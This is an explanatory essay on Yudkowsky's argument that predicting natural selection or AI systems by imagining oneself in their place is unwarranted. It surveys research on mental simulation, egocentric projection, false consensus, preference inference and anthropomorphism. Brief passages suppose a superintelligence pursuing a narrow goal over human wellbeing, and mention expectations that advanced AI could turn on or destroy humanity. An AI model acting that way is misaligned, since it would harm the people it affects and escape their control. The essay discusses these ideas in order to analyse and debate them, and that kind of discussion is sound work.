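# Predicting evolution and AI by analogy with the human mind

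## The argument and its terms

People often predict what someone else will do by imagining themselves in that person's place and noticing what they would want to do. Some biologists have used the same method to predict evolution, and some engineers have used it to predict AI systems. Between 2001 and 2008, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument that this method works on people because human minds share a design, and that it misleads when applied to something with a different design.

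Jürgen Schmidhuber, a prominent machine learning scientist, suggested giving a superintelligent AI the single goal of finding simple explanations for everything it has observed. He argued that science seeks simple explanations and that people often find simple things beautiful (a symmetrical face takes half the description of an irregular one). Humans produce both science and art, so such an AI ought to find them interesting and protect them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the AI could achieve this goal much more easily in other ways. It could build huge numbers of devices that each turn a short "seed" number into a long and complicated stream of data, and then reveal the seed. Each device would supply a puzzle with a simple answer, without any need for humans.

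They guess that Schmidhuber reached his view by picturing a person who is very fond of simple explanations. Such a person would find the seed machines hollow. The counterexample doesn't depend on this guess.

### Terms

An *optimisation process*, or optimiser, is any process, with or without a mind, that searches among possibilities and keeps those that score better on some criterion. For example, a car's route planner compares roads and keeps the fastest combination. The *selection criterion* is what the process actually scores, which for the route planner is travel time. A driver who also cares about the state of the road may end up on a farm track, because the planner doesn't score road surface. For natural selection, the criterion is reproductive success. In machine learning, it is often a "loss", a number that measures how far a network's output is from a target.

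*Introspection* is looking into one's own mind to learn what one thinks, wants or would do, as when a shopper asks herself whether she would wear a coat. *Mental simulation* uses this ability to predict someone else. The predictor imagines having the beliefs and wants she thinks the other person has, and sees what she would decide. For example, someone might predict how a friend will take a cancelled dinner by imagining that she had cooked all afternoon herself.

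*Anthropomorphism* means attributing human mental traits to something that is not human, as a driver does when he calls his car stubborn. The attribution may be right or wrong. In a December 2005 lecture, published in *The Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2006), Yudkowsky used the word more narrowly to mean making something into a human shape "when it is not". His definition makes all anthropomorphism a mistake, so only the wider one lets us ask when it is justified.

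### The steps and what they require

The argument runs as follows.

1. People predict other minds by using their own minds as the model.
2. This succeeds because the predictor and the person predicted share a design.
3. Human ancestors needed detailed models of other humans and of no other minds.
4. Natural selection and machine learning systems do not share the human design.
5. So a prediction about them that comes from consulting one's own mind has no warrant.

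In his 2008 post *Humans in Funny Suits*, Yudkowsky argues that people predict each other by using their own minds as the model. Nobody can build a brain, or write a program that predicts people as well as an ordinary person does, so he concludes that this ability must come from running the same machinery rather than from an abstract understanding of how brains work. He expects the objection that other people have different moods and beliefs, and answers that the predictor treats these as settings. To predict an angry person, she imposes a shadow of that person's anger on her own brain and lets it run.

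The argument requires that people predict each other mainly by simulation, and their inability to state psychological rules does not quite establish this. Native speakers follow rules of grammar that they could not write down. People might likewise predict each other with psychological rules that they cannot state, an account that psychologists have long contrasted with simulation. If people rely mainly on learned rules, they could learn new ones for a new kind of thing, and the later steps of the argument would be much weaker.

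The argument for a shared design comes from genetics. If an adaptation needs *n* interdependent genes, and each occurs independently in a fraction *p* of the population, then a fraction *p*ⁿ of organisms has the complete working set. In a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky (2006) gives the example of ten genes at 50% frequency, where (1/2)¹⁰, or one organism in 1,024, has all ten. His lecture uses six genes at 10%, which gives one in a million. A gene that helps only when others are present has almost no selective advantage until those others are common. Complex machinery therefore has to evolve piece by piece, and each piece must be nearly universal before selection favours the next. Evolutionary psychologists call the resulting shared design the psychic unity of humankind.

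The calculation applies to machinery with interdependent parts and allows for differences of degree. All robins have wings, but some have smoother feathers. People differ in temperament, and a hot-tempered person may badly misjudge a placid one. So the claim about shared design also requires that people differ mainly in ways a simulator can adjust for, which they often do. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that people have died because they assumed somebody else would act as they would. Even among humans, both similarity and the success of the method vary.

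The claim about human ancestors explains why people make the error without noticing, but the conclusion does not depend on it. In Yudkowsky's account, ancestors only had to tame animals or catch them in nets, for which a cruder model would do. That claim about prehistory might be wrong. But if the method works through shared design, and evolution lacks that design, then the prediction is unjustified regardless of how ancestors dealt with animals. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, wrote that the relevant instincts have "no built-in delimiters" because humans were the only intelligent beings around, so there was no selection for a way to switch them off.

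His chapter supports this with a 1996 study by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. Their subjects professed that God could be in many places and attend to many events at once. They then read stories in which, for example, God saves people from drowning. When they retold the stories or answered questions about them, they described a God who was in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group read matching stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth, and made the same mistake, though to a lesser degree. A story relates events one after another, which may encourage the mistake. Still, the subjects' stated beliefs evidently did not determine what they pictured.

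It is easy to accept that natural selection lacks the design of a human mind. It builds complex organisms without emotions or foresight, and no argument could persuade it. Much the same is true of a training process, the procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a network. The claim is harder to establish for the trained model, which is distinct from the process that produced it. Yudkowsky asks readers to picture a huge map of possible minds, where all humans fit in one tiny circle, all biological life fits in a slightly larger one, and the rest of the map contains neither. He writes that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia.

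But the size of the space of possible minds does not show where in it a given system lies. Yudkowsky himself allows in his lecture that sufficiently skilled programmers could build an AI with humanlike emotions. The claim therefore has to be checked system by system, and language models, which learn from human writing, are the obvious difficult case.

The conclusion also relies on a premise missing from the list, that only a shared design could make such a prediction trustworthy. Chess provides a counterexample. In February 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue offered Garry Kasparov, then world champion, a pawn sacrifice that he called "a wonderful and extremely human move" and said he might have played himself. Deep Blue found the move by searching through an enormous number of positions and scoring them with a fairly simple evaluator. It had no passion for the game and nothing like a grandmaster's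 feel for pawn structure. Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story to show that a machine need not play "mechanically". The story also shows introspection giving the right answer about a very alien optimiser when Kasparov's theory of what computers could do gave the wrong one. The goal in chess is always to win, and in many positions few moves serve it well. When a problem has so few good solutions, two quite different optimisers can arrive at the same one.

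### How the error happens

Most problems leave more room than that, and Yudkowsky's post *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, also from 2008, describes what goes wrong in them. He treats the human brain as an optimiser too, one that produces options its owner would rank highly. An efficient brain never formulates most of the bad options. Members of a tribe facing a food shortage might propose a limit of one child per couple. They would not consider hopping everywhere on one leg, or having as many children as possible and eating their neighbours' children.

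How high an option ranks depends on the optimiser ranking it. Natural selection does not rank cannibalism low out of distaste, as a person might, and when the biologist Michael Wade selected laboratory beetles for small populations, cannibalism was among the results. So a person who consults her own mind to predict evolution scores the options wrongly, and she may also never think of the option that evolution will produce. Nothing alerts her that her list is incomplete.

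In Yudkowsky's experience, pointing this out rarely helps. A biologist who hears that evolution doesn't work like him seldom withdraws his prediction, and instead finds a reason why natural selection, by its own criterion, should produce the result he predicted. The chapter gives a comic example about pulp magazine covers that show a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman. Told that a giant insect would presumably prefer other giant insects, the illustrator answers that an advanced alien would notice how much nicer soft skin is and re-engineer itself to like it. This answer fails because an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change.

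Yudkowsky concludes that if introspection produced the belief, no later argument changes where it came from. That is true, but people can later find a good argument for a belief with a poor origin. Critics have to assess that argument on its merits, and the belief's origin is only a reason to check each step carefully.

### Where the argument comes from

*Creating Friendly AI*, a nearly book-length work from June 2001, contains the core of the argument. Yudkowsky wrote it at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The 2005 lecture adds the genetics of shared design and the remark that natural selection is a powerful optimiser and "definitely not a person". The chapter, whose draft is dated 31 August 2006, contains the claim, which is not in the lecture, that humans evolved to understand each other by using themselves as the model. The two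 blog posts of 2008 develop the psychology.

The observation that people project themselves onto the world is far older. Hume wrote in *The Natural History of Religion* (1757) that "There is an universal tendency among mankind to conceive all beings like themselves". He said that people see faces in the moon and armies in the clouds, and ascribe malice or goodwill to whatever hurts or pleases them. He added that even philosophers had attributed a horror of the vacuum to inanimate matter.

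Hume's explanation differs from Yudkowsky's. Hume thought that people who are ignorant of the causes of their fortunes, and anxious about them, attribute to those causes the qualities they know best, their own. He added that this tendency operates "if not corrected by experience and reflection". Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about correcting the habit. He writes that no simple act of will can remove it, though he recommends studying evolutionary biology, preferably with the mathematics, as practice against it.

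### How strong the conclusion is

"No warrant" can mean several things, and a little probability makes the differences exact. Suppose that a person asks herself what she would do in a system's place and gets the answer *A*. Her answer is evidence that the system will do *A* only if this ratio is greater than 1:

P(she gets *A*, given that the system will do *A*) / P(she gets *A*, given that it will not)

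For predictions about other people the ratio is usually well above 1. For evolution or an AI system, there are three possible claims:

- **Less reliable.** The ratio is lower than it is for people, but still above 1.
- **No evidence without an independent reason for similarity.** The ratio is 1 unless the predictor has separate grounds to expect a match, such as knowledge of how the system came about or of how few good solutions the problem has.
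- **Always worthless.** The ratio is 1 whatever else the predictor knows.

Yudkowsky's texts contain wording for all of them. The mildest is in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, which says that putting oneself in another's shoes "works better" if the shoes resemble one's own. The harshest are in the early work. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that the built-in instincts "will only produce accurate results for human minds", and his chapter says that the enormous space of possible minds "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning". Read literally, this means that such predictions are always worthless, and the Deep Blue game is enough to refute it.

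He argues most carefully that a predictor needs an independent reason to expect the system to resemble her. *Anthropomorphic Optimism* describes the fallacy as expecting one's brain to predict something whose causal structure gives "no license to expect any such thing", which implies that a different causal structure might give one. The later supplement likewise calls it invalid to assume humanlike emotions in an AI "without further argument". A predictor could object that there is always some small chance that the system resembles her, which would push the ratio slightly above 1. But all of the evidence would then come from that chance, and she would still have to say why she believes in it.

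Yudkowsky and Soares recommend a form of perspective-taking in which a person imagines caring only about some objective X and looks for ways to get more of it. The person searches with her own mind but judges the options by the other system's criterion. They claim only limited power for this exercise. If a human can see a more efficient way to get X than keeping people happy, a superintelligence that cares only about X will not settle for keeping people happy. The exercise cannot show what the superintelligence would do instead, because it may find options that no human would think of.

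A missing warrant also does not make the prediction false or support the opposite prediction. For example, some people expect future AIs to turn on humanity out of resentment at years of unpaid work. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this argument because it assumes that a machine would feel about unpaid work as a person would, but they still think advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity.

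## How people predict other people

In 1986 the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed that people predict each other by using their own minds to work through the other person's situation. Gordon called this simulation and Heal called it replication, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, most readers took the terms to mean the same thing. A third philosopher, Alvin Goldman, soon defended a different form of the idea. All three argued against the common view that people understand each other by applying an unspoken theory of how minds work. Yudkowsky's argument starts from the simulationist view that people use their own minds as the model.

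### Simulation step by step

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published a test in 1983 that makes a convenient example. A boy puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a different cupboard. Where will he look when he comes back? On the simulation account, an adult who hears this story answers it roughly like this:

1. She takes on the boy's beliefs and wants. She imagines wanting chocolate and having left it in the first cupboard.
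2. She keeps out what she knows and he doesn't, namely that the chocolate has moved.
3. She runs her own decision-making on these inputs, as she would for a choice of her own, but without acting on the result.
4. She gets the answer "go to the first cupboard" and attributes that decision to the boy.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, people who predict others by simulation don't need general knowledge about how beliefs and wants lead to actions, because they go through the other person's mental process themselves.

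Gordon and Goldman disagree about the last step. Goldman thinks the adult has to recognise the state that the simulation has produced in her and then infer that the boy is in the same state. In *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, Gordon argues that people usually do neither. Suppose she sees a puddle in a stranger's path. She treats the puddle simply as a fact, and the same fact that would make her step aside leads her to expect that he will. If he walks straight into it, she looks for a difference between them, notices that he was staring at his phone, and removes the puddle from the inputs to her simulation of him. Gordon's main argument is that this is efficient, because a brain that already contains a working planner can use it as a stand-in for other planners of the same kind and store only the differences. He compares this to video compression, where each frame serves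 as the prediction of the next and the file records only what changed.

In Goldman's version, every prediction includes a step from "I would" to "he will", which a careful person could stop and question. Gordon's version has no such step, and the predictor just leaves her own inputs in place. A biologist who predicted natural selection this way would have made no assumption of similarity that he could notice. That might explain why, in Yudkowsky's experience, such people defend their predictions so readily.

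### The theory account

The developmental psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman defended the rival view in their 1992 paper *Why the Child's Theory of Mind Really Is a Theory*. They held that children learn generalisations about minds and revise them as scientists revise theories. A three-year-old usually says that the boy will look where the chocolate is now, and a five-year-old usually gets the answer right. On Gopnik and Wellman's account, the older child has replaced a theory that left out false beliefs with one that includes them. A simulationist can say instead that the older child has become better at the second step, keeping their own knowledge out.

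Much of the evidence fits both the theory account and the simulation account. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum built a model of how people infer someone's goal from their movements, and they favoured the theory account. But as Gordon points out, they acknowledged that simulation would explain their data just as well. *Folk psychology* (2011), a reprinted critique of Gordon and Goldman, concludes that simulation theory is "very implausible". Perner also argued against simulation at first, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia he later defended a mixture of theory and simulation.

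People probably predict each other by a mixture of methods. In *The Ordinary and Extraordinary Struggle of Social Life*, Schroeder lists three ways people work out what is in another mind: they project from their own, apply a stereotype, and draw conclusions from what the other person does and says. Gordon also accepts that experience adjusts a simulation before it starts. For example, someone who has known her brother for thirty years doesn't begin by assuming that he shares her taste in music.

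Even if Gopnik and Wellman are entirely right, part of Yudkowsky's argument is unaffected. Someone who predicts evolution by asking what she herself would do still needs a reason to expect evolution to do the same, however she normally predicts her friends. But the theory account could undermine his claim that people will keep making this mistake and find it very hard to stop. If people predict by theory, their first guesses about a new kind of thing will still be bad, because they learned all their generalisations from human beings, but they could then learn better ones. One commenter on *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, a blog post by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, raises this possibility, noting that people have long dealt successfully with traders from distant civilisations and that they learn to read animals once they get used to them.

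Someone who predicts others by simulating them can also learn, by correcting her starting point. So the dispute between the accounts matters less than it first appears, and a lot depends on how well people make these corrections.

### Starting from oneself and stopping too soon

*Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004) proposes that people guess another person's view by starting from their own and moving away from it in small jumps. After each jump they check whether the new position is plausible, and they stop at the first one that is.

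In one experiment, 70 students listened to answering-machine messages. In one message, a man named Tom tells a friend that he has to see a certain comedian to believe how hilarious he is. Half of the time the students had read that Tom loved the show, and half of the time that he hated it, so they took the message as sincere or sarcastic. Some students judged what Tom meant, on a scale from −1 (sincere) to 1 (sarcastic). Their ratings averaged 0.61 after bad experiences and −0.52 after good ones. Others judged how the friend would take the message. The friend knew nothing about Tom's evening and would hear the same words in either case, so these students should have given the same answer in both. Their ratings averaged 0.34 and −0.27, which means they corrected for the friend's ignorance only about halfway.

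In a second experiment, with 96 students, time pressure made a large difference. Students who had three seconds to answer expected the friend to hear sarcasm 66% of the time after a bad experience and 28% of the time after a good one. Students who took as long as they liked expected it 50% and 45% of the time, a gap that was not statistically significant. The hurried students also took longer to answer that the friend would hear the message differently from them (1,013 milliseconds) than to answer that he would hear it the same way (820 milliseconds), as one would expect if they started from their own view.

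Offering a prize for accuracy also improved people's predictions. Epley and colleagues gave 61 students Coke and Pepsi, told them which was which, and asked how many people could tell the drinks apart without being told. The students guessed 64.8% on average when there was no prize, and 54.4% when the best guess could win a $50 gift certificate. In an earlier test, people who hadn't been told got it right half the time, as they would by chance.

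These people knew what to correct for. They can easily see that the friend hasn't heard about Tom's evening, and a student with time to think can allow for that fully. Under the stopping rule, predictions should be worse when the predictor knows less. Suppose her own view is at 0 and she would accept any answer between *a* and *b* as plausible. She stops at *a*. If the truth is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, she falls short by (*b* − *a*)/2 on average. She knows her friends well, so for them the range is narrow and the error is small. For something very unfamiliar, almost any answer may seem plausible, so she will stop close to her own view.

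This extends the model beyond what Epley and colleagues tested. They suspected that people may not start from themselves when the other group is radically different, because their own view then seems irrelevant. People do seem to start from themselves with other humans, even in very simple tasks. In an experiment that Schroeder describes, a "director" asked people to move "the smallest truck" on a set of shelves. The director could not see the smallest one, so he or she had to mean a different truck. Even so, 51% of children and 21% of adults reached for the one the director could not see.

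### When one's own choice is good evidence

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a large sandwich board. The board read "Eat at Joe's" for half of them and "Repent" for the other half. The students could refuse and still get their course credit; 48 agreed and 32 refused. Each student then estimated how many others would agree. Those who had agreed estimated 62% on average, and those who had refused estimated 33%, so both groups thought they were in the majority. The same pattern appeared in questionnaires on topics ranging from shyness to the discovery of extraterrestrial life. On 32 of 34 items, students who put themselves in a category thought it was more common than other students did.

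Ross and colleagues called this a false consensus, but some of it is sound reasoning. A student's own choice is one observation of how students choose. Suppose that before deciding she had no idea how many would agree, and thought every percentage from 0 to 100 equally likely. After observing *k* agreements among *n* students, her best estimate of the proportion who agree is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

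A student who has observed only her own choice should estimate that 2/3 of students would agree if she agreed, and 1/3 if she refused. The students' average estimates were close to this, at 62% and 33%. The ratio that measures how much evidence introspection provides is 2 here, because her own choice is twice as likely if another student will make the same choice as if he won't.

The close match is partly luck, because a real student already knows something about her fellow students. In later experiments, people kept giving their own answer extra weight even when they had statistics about how others had answered, which is harder to defend.

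The calculation is useful mainly because it shows the assumption that introspection depends on. The student's choice is evidence about the group's choices because she belongs to the group and, as far as she knows, is typical of it. A person's mind does not belong to a group that includes natural selection, so anyone who consults her own mind to predict natural selection needs a different reason to expect a match.

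### Hunger, thirst and cold

A person can also mispredict people who are just like her if she is wrong about herself. In *Changing Places*, Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) describe two steps in predicting how someone will react in an emotional situation. The predictor first estimates how she would react in that person's place, then adjusts for the differences between them. They argue that significant errors often arise in the first step, because people underestimate how much hunger, fear or pain would change what they want.

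In a 2003 study by Van Boven and Loewenstein, participants read about three hikers in Alaska who had to go without food for several days. When asked to imagine what the hikers thought and felt, 79% mentioned putting themselves in the hikers' place. In work from the same year, people who were about to exercise and people who had just finished were asked to imagine being lost without food or water. Those who had finished, and were warm and thirsty, thought that thirst would bother them more. Exercise doesn't change how a person's mind is designed, so the predictors were using the right kind of machinery but giving it the wrong input, their current physical state.

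People imagine themselves in another person's place even when they could never be in that position. Van Boven and colleagues asked 139 students to imagine the feelings of either Tom, a businessman treated for testicular cancer, or Sheila, whose son nearly died during birth. The students then rated how much they had mentally traded places, from −3 (not at all) to +3 (it was their main strategy). Men's ratings averaged 1.73 for Tom and 0.98 for Sheila, and women's averaged 2.17 for Sheila and 1.27 for Tom. Students traded places less when the experience was more foreign to them, but their average ratings were still well above zero. When asked what similar experiences they had had, some students mentioned "Serious flu" and anger at a professor over unfair grading.

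Gordon suggests that children learn early not to attribute their own pains, hunger and other bodily sensations to other people, who are unlikely to share them. Some experiments on cold and thirst count against this. *We don't project our visceral states* (2012), a summary of two experiments, reports that people standing outside in winter overestimated how much the cold bothered others, and that people who had eaten salty snacks without water made the same mistake about thirst. Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Projection of visceral needs*, likewise found that thirsty people project their thirst more strongly when they haven't been able to drink.

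In both of the earlier experiments, the effect disappeared when participants thought that the other people held opposing political views. Yudkowsky's 2001 claim that the instinct has no built-in delimiters therefore seems too strong, because people do stop projecting onto those they see as different. But they are poor judges of which differences matter, since a conservative and a liberal get cold at about the same temperature. If the sense of difference that stops projection depends on politics rather than physiology, people may also keep projecting onto something that merely seems familiar.

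### What people do not know about themselves

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right and gave reasons such as the quality of the knit. None mentioned the pair's position, and when the experimenters suggested that it might have mattered, nearly all denied it.

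Critics of simulation can cite results like this one. If people predict each other by using the same mental processes they use to make their own choices, a person who imagines the row of stockings should also feel drawn to the right-hand pair, and should predict the effect without being able to explain it. But such results surprise people, as one would expect if they were applying a theory that shoppers choose stockings for their quality. A simulationist can reply that an imagined row of stockings lacks whatever drew shoppers to the right in the real one, just as imagined thirst lacks the force of real thirst. This reply is fair, but it implies that simulation is reliable only where imagination can supply the relevant inputs.

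The result also casts some doubt on the evidence for simulation. The students who said they had imagined themselves in the hikers' place were explaining how they had reached a judgement, and Nisbett and Wilson found such explanations unreliable. The time-pressure experiments are better evidence because they don't rely on people's accounts of their own thinking.

People can also be wrong about how alike their minds are. In 1880 Francis Galton published a survey asking people to picture their breakfast table and describe how bright and clear the image was. Some reported images as vivid as the real scene. Many of the scientists he asked had no mental images and had always assumed that "the mind's eye" was a figure of speech. People who did see images found it just as hard to believe that others didn't.

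People with mental images and people without them each assumed that everyone else was like them. Nothing in ordinary life showed them otherwise, because both can eat the same breakfast and describe it afterwards equally well. Someone may therefore predict her neighbours successfully for years while being quite wrong about what goes on in their heads. Her success is evidence that their minds work like hers, but only in the ways that affect the behaviour she has been predicting.

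### Why human minds should be alike at all

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides gave the standard genetic explanation for why projection works as often as it does despite such differences in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990). They emphasised sexual reproduction, which breaks up each parent's combination of genes and gives every child a new one. If two parents had differently designed mental machinery, and each design depended on many genes, their children would inherit an incomplete set of genes for both. Complex machinery can therefore persist only if nearly everyone has the genes for it. Yudkowsky's calculation about interdependent genes is part of the same line of argument.

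They had to explain why people still vary so much genetically. Part of their answer was that parasites adapt to the most common proteins in their hosts, so hosts with slightly unusual proteins have an advantage. This makes people's proteins vary a lot while their overall design varies little. Men and women differ in complex ways, but each sex carries nearly all the genes for both designs, and a genetic switch determines which one develops.

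The argument is compatible with several kinds of difference between people. It takes many genes to build a mechanism, but one faulty gene can disable it, which is why red-green colour blindness is common among men. The differences Galton found might be of this kind or differences of degree. The argument also covers only what people inherit. Much of what makes neighbours predictable is learned, and someone from a distant culture is much harder to predict despite having the same inherited design. Gordon points out that a child who sees an adult frightened by something becomes frightened of it too, so growing up together makes people more alike. He thinks that for most of human history people dealt almost entirely with members of their own small group, who knew the same places and feared the same things, and that simple projection would have worked well for them.

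The social intelligence hypothesis tries to explain why humans became so good at predicting each other. Nicholas Humphrey argued in 1976 that primates need their intelligence mainly for dealing with each other, rather than for finding food or using tools. Robin Dunbar later proposed that life in large groups and close pair bonds drove the growth of the human brain. If they are right, human ancestors were under strong selection to predict other humans in particular, as Yudkowsky's third step requires.

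The best-known evidence comes from comparing children with apes. Two-year-old children do about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans on tasks with physical objects, such as using a tool to open a box. Schroeder reports that the children do considerably better than the apes at working out what someone else is planning to do. But humans ran these tests, so only the children were predicting a member of their own species. Some of their advantage may come from sharing a design with the person they were predicting.

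The evidence from brain size is disputed. Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Fruit is harder to find than leaves, and the fruit eaters had larger brains. Even if Humphrey and Dunbar's hypothesis is right, natural selection could have favoured either simulation or theory as a way of predicting one's companions.

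### Why behaviour does not settle what someone wants

Besides predicting what others will do, people also infer what others want. It is easy to overlook that this relies on people being similar to each other. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observed behaviour determines an agent's goals without some assumption about how rational the agent is.

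They describe an agent by two things. The *reward function R* gives a number for how much the agent wants each action in each situation. The *planner p* is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. Together they produce a *policy*, a complete list of what the agent does in every situation:

*p*(*R*) = policy

An observer sees only the policy and has to work backwards to *p* and *R*. Suppose that a woman always goes indoors when it rains. At least three descriptions fit her behaviour:

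| Planner | Reward for going in | Reward for staying out | What the planner does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | +1 | −1 | picks the highest reward | goes in |
| Perfectly perverse | −1 | +1 | picks the lowest reward | goes in |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | goes in whatever the rewards are | goes in |

In the first description she wants to be dry and is good at getting what she wants. In the second she longs to be soaked and makes exactly the wrong choice every time. It may seem that she would eventually give herself away, but she can't. Armstrong and Mindermann define the perverse planner −*p* as the one that treats every reward function as the original planner would treat its opposite, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). If she also has the opposite wants, then

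−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

The two minus signs cancel in every situation, so both descriptions give the same policy. This works for any planner, including one with ordinary human biases. For any reward function at all, there is also some planner that turns it into the observed behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest description, as scientists regularly do with theories that fit the same data, doesn't favour the sensible one. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for the perverse description is the program for the sensible one with an instruction to reverse two signs, so it is hardly any longer. The indifferent description is even simpler, because it contains only the behaviour, which every correct description has to reproduce.

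They also argue that the description people would find reasonable is more complicated than these. For example, it would have to specify how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. They support this conjecture with examples but do not prove it. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language that makes any chosen description very short.

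Yet people can easily tell what the woman in the rain wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. People don't fully agree on them. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about the rational choice in some well-known gambles, or change their minds after hearing an argument. But they agree enough to rule out the perverse planner without considering it.

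In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Armstrong suggests that these assumptions come from something like an empathy module that humans share. This module lets people read each other fairly well, but also leads them to see motives in the weather and the stock market. He expects that humans and an alien species would misread each other's motives no matter how much information they had.

A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that people can learn what "motivation" means from examples, just as they learn what a doorknob is, and that aliens could do so too without having human motives themselves. Armstrong answered that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas goals are interpretations that people put on an agent. The commenter replied that a new factory worker can learn what it means for a machine to be "flooping" by hearing a colleague use the word often enough. He said aliens could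 learn what humans mean by "wants to take a walk" in the same way, from enough labelled examples.

An alien could learn to use the human word, as the commenter says. But the labels in his examples come from humans, who already used their shared assumptions to decide who wants what. His method passes those assumptions on to the alien, so it still depends on them, and it provides no labels for a new kind of agent whose wants nobody knows how to judge.

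This affects the hope that people could simply learn a new theory for a new kind of mind. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof holds even if the observer knows in advance everything the agent will do, so it doesn't limit how well people can learn to predict behaviour. The difficulty is in learning what the agent wants, which someone might need to know to help it. A friend who believes the woman wants to be dry will offer her an umbrella, while one who believes she wants to be wet will lock the door before she reaches it. Her past behaviour fits both beliefs equally well. The friends can choose between them because they know what it is like to be caught in the rain and have good reason to think she is built like them.

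## Animals, objects and the grounds for analogy

People can be almost as sure of what a cardboard triangle wants as they are that the woman in the rain wants to stay dry. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, the psychologists Heider and Simmel (1944) made a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, although even she ended up calling the large triangle "He". The other 33 saw living things, usually people. In a typical account, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight.

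Heider and Simmel told another 36 women to treat the shapes as people, and the women agreed closely about the shapes' characters. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar, and 33 said that the disc went into the house to escape the fight. Heider and Simmel then showed the film backwards to a group of 44. Nearly all of them still saw human actions, but their stories had much less in common. One was about a prisoner and his executioner, another about parents quarrelling over a child, and another about Man, Woman, Evil and Fate.

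People can therefore agree about what something wants even when it wants nothing. The women shared assumptions about which movements go with which motives, and the film showed those movements. For example, the large triangle hits the small one more often than the small one hits back. Even Heider and Simmel wrote in their list of scenes that the triangles "fight", because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too hard to follow.

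### What triggers anthropomorphism

People don't treat everything as if it were human. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes that people anthropomorphise more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind, when they need to understand or predict something's behaviour, and when they want company.

Even a slight resemblance to a human can bring to mind what we know about people. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, showed 63 students films of robots, animated shapes and toys such as a plastic Godzilla. Each student saw some films slowed down, some speeded up and some at about the pace of a person walking. The students judged the figures more conscious, thoughtful and intelligent at the human pace, although the actions were the same. In a survey of 240 people, respondents also attributed more of a mind to animals that seemed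 to move at close to human speed, whereas the weight of an animal's brain made no detectable difference. Part of this may be a general liking for normal speeds, since Hernandez, Preston and Hepler, in *Timescale Halo*, found that people also judge a person more favourably for walking at an average pace.

Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) studied the need to predict in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*. They showed 63 people six videos of a robot and stopped each one before the end. In one, a person hits the robot, and the viewer learns that it will either strike back or retract. Half the viewers had to predict what came next and earned a dollar for each correct answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the robot's mind, intentions and feelings at 2.20 on average, compared with 1.65 for viewers who had nothing to predict. Having a reason to predict correctly moved viewers towards believing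 that the robot had a mind like theirs, but both ratings are low, so most viewers were still far from that belief.

In another experiment, Waytz and colleagues had people describe a dog, a robot, an alarm clock and some moving shapes. For two of these, people had to imagine a human mind at work, and for the other two they had to describe only observable behaviour. They felt better able to understand and predict the two for which they had imagined a mind. They made no actual predictions, so the experiment shows only that their confidence rose. If imagining a mind makes people feel able to predict something whether or not they can, they have little reason to stop imagining one.

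The evidence that wanting company leads people to anthropomorphise is weaker. *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008) reports that lonely people, and people made to feel lonely in experiments, saw gadgets or animals as more humanlike or believed more strongly in beings such as God. The Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism* describes an experiment in which people pictured being with either someone they trusted or an acquaintance, then read about four gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls off the nightstand. Those who had pictured someone they trusted saw the gadgets as less humanlike. But Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) surveyed 885 Americans for *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism* and found little or no link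 between long-term loneliness and anthropomorphism. Their survey did not test the effect of making people feel lonely for a few minutes. It did find that people anthropomorphised gadgets more when the gadgets seemed harder to control, which supports the account based on prediction.

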